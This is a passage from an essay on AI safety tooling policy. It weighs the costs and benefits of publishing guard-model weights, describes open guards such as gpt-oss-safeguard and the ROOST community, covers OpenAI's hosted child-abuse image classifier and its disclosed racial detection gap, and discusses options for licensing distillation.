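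Whether publishing the guard does more good than harm depends mostly on what it protects. On a forum, an attacker who gets past it posts some abuse. But suppose the same guard is also the main safeguard on a model that could help with a mass-casualty weapon, and that publishing its weights raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. That adds $10 million a year of expected harm and turns the gain of $1.3 million into a loss of $8.7 million. The gain disappears once the added chance exceeds about 1 in 77,000, and no existing test of guards could measure a chance that small. A developer could publish the forum guard and keep a separate one private for the dangerous model.

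The value of releasing the prompts depends mainly on the share of attackers who could not get the same material elsewhere. This share is 2% in the table because harmful requests are easy to find or write. If the collection also contained detailed answers that were hard to find, the share might be 40%, and the release would have a net value of −$710,000. The release breaks even at a share of about 12%. Gating would recover much of the value. If the developer approved 80% of the defenders, copies reached 5% of the attackers who lacked the material, and screening cost $30,000, the net value would be +$150,000.

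The value of the flaw-finding model depends on how many flaws defenders fix. The benefit of $10,000 per defender assumes that they fix half of the flaws they find, and that fixing all of them would be worth $20,000. In Anthropic's scan of open-source projects, maintainers had patched about 14% of the reported flaws by late May, though they had only had a few weeks. If defenders fix 14% of flaws, the release loses $22 million. They would have to fix 36% for it to break even. The real loss at 14% would probably be larger, because unrepaired flaws also give attackers more to exploit.

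A hosted service for vetted users might reach only 1,000 of the 5,000 defenders who lack an equivalent, and add $1 million of harm. Its net benefit would be $9 million if those users repaired half of the flaws and $1.8 million if they repaired 14%. Publishing the weights would be worth $5 million more than the hosted service in the first case and about $24 million less in the second. The developer should therefore start with vetted access and measure how many flaws its users repair.

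### ROOST and its model community

Most of the permission problem disappears when a laboratory releases a guard itself. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy it. ROOST helped identify what developers needed, tested the model and wrote its documentation. The same day, ROOST launched the ROOST Model Community, a group open to anyone, where people who moderate online services share results and deal directly with the makers of open safety models.

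*Open Collaboration in Action* (Chang, Jernite and Shen) describes an event that ROOST, OpenAI and Hugging Face held for 75 people that December. Participants tested their own policies, attacked the models and built tools, including one to help staff review appeals. One group tested policies written in languages other than English for humanitarian work, a use that a large laboratory might neglect. By then gpt-oss-safeguard had over 40,000 downloads a month, while an older classifier that only detects sexual images had 90.5 million. Download counts include automated repeats, but the difference suggests that many operators want a small tool for one job.

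Developers outside the large laboratories also contribute to the community. In May 2026, the company Zentropi added CoPE-B-A4B, an open guard that reads an operator's policy and, according to ROOST (2026), runs quickly and cheaply. OpenAI has also made its guard more useful without changing the weights, by publishing ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). An operator can use these policies with a copy of the guard it downloaded months earlier.

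### OpenAI's child-safety classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI chose instead to withhold the weights of a classifier for images of child sexual abuse and offer it as a free hosted service. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations must apply, and OpenAI approves only those able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that collects such reports. ROOST attributes this to the sensitivity of the material.

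The condition makes sense because a flag is only an estimate that someone has to check before accusing a user of a serious crime. It could have excluded most small services, but ROOST's free program Coop provides both the review and the reporting. The condition still excludes a researcher who wants to study the classifier but runs no service.

Full openness was impossible because nobody could publish the training set. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases, and possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries. OpenAI could in principle have published the weights alone. Services could then have checked private images on their own machines, but offenders could also have studied a copy undetected. A hosted service seems the better choice for a tool this sensitive, especially because OpenAI can correct it for every user at once.

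OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model was made and how well it works, for a classifier that detects child abuse images. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports from the card that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. Outsiders can't retrain the classifier to correct this gap, but they know about it from the model card, and an operator can lower the classifier's threshold or add human review.

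Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for the disclosure, which ROOST describes as the first model card for a classifier of this kind. Some of them work for ROOST, which helped with the launch, but the praise seems fair because rival tools may have similar gaps that nobody can see. In OpenAI's own evaluation, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the classifier found about as many abusive images as the company's existing tool but flagged an estimated 48% fewer images overall, leaving reviewers about half as many to look at.

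A developer can be open about a tool's faults without publishing its weights. But many open-weight releases come with too little information for an operator to choose a threshold.

### Ways to ease the conflict over access

A safety exemption in providers' terms would let customers publish guards trained on a closed model's answers. OpenAI already allows private classifiers, so it would only have to drop the ban on sharing them. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that would have to agree, does not propose such an exemption in its brief on distillation.

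An exemption should depend on what the student model can produce, not on its stated purpose, since anyone can describe a flaw-finding model as defensive. Teams would also need a way to register their projects, or the provider's automated defences might still close their accounts. The exemption wouldn't stop a censor from training a classifier, but neither does the existing exception for private classifiers. The main obstacle to an exemption is probably commercial, since free guard models take some moderation work away from the companies' paid models.

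Providers could instead license fixed sets of labels for anyone to train on. The Forum's brief does not mention this, although OpenAI did something similar when it released a moderation dataset with a research paper in 2022. A label set would remain usable after the provider retired the teacher model, and the provider could leave out hazardous material. But the provider would also choose the policy and languages in advance, so an online forum with unusual rules would gain little.

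OpenAI has already sponsored up to $50,000 in research credits for selected participants at the December event. At GPT-6.1-Sol's prices, $50,000 would buy about 18 million labels, far more than most guards need. But credits don't give a team permission to publish models it trains on the answers, so they are more useful for testing a guard, or for a team that already has permission.

The most practical way to provide guards is for laboratories to make and release their own, as OpenAI has done and ROOST encourages. Other developers can then use these guards as teachers. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised if it happens within a company or if the teacher is an open model with a permissive licence. The charity could therefore run gpt-oss-safeguard itself, train a smaller guard on the model's labels and publish the result. Even if it used a paid service, 100,000 labels from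 the 20-billion-parameter version would cost about $8, or roughly $22 with a long policy.

The charity would give up some quality, mostly on long policies with interacting rules. Laboratories also choose which guards to release and when to update them. A permissive licence partly makes up for this by letting others add a neglected language or rule without asking permission.

This arrangement would not work as well for finding software flaws, because a laboratory's own open student model could directly help attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic instead give vetted users access to this capability through hosted models.
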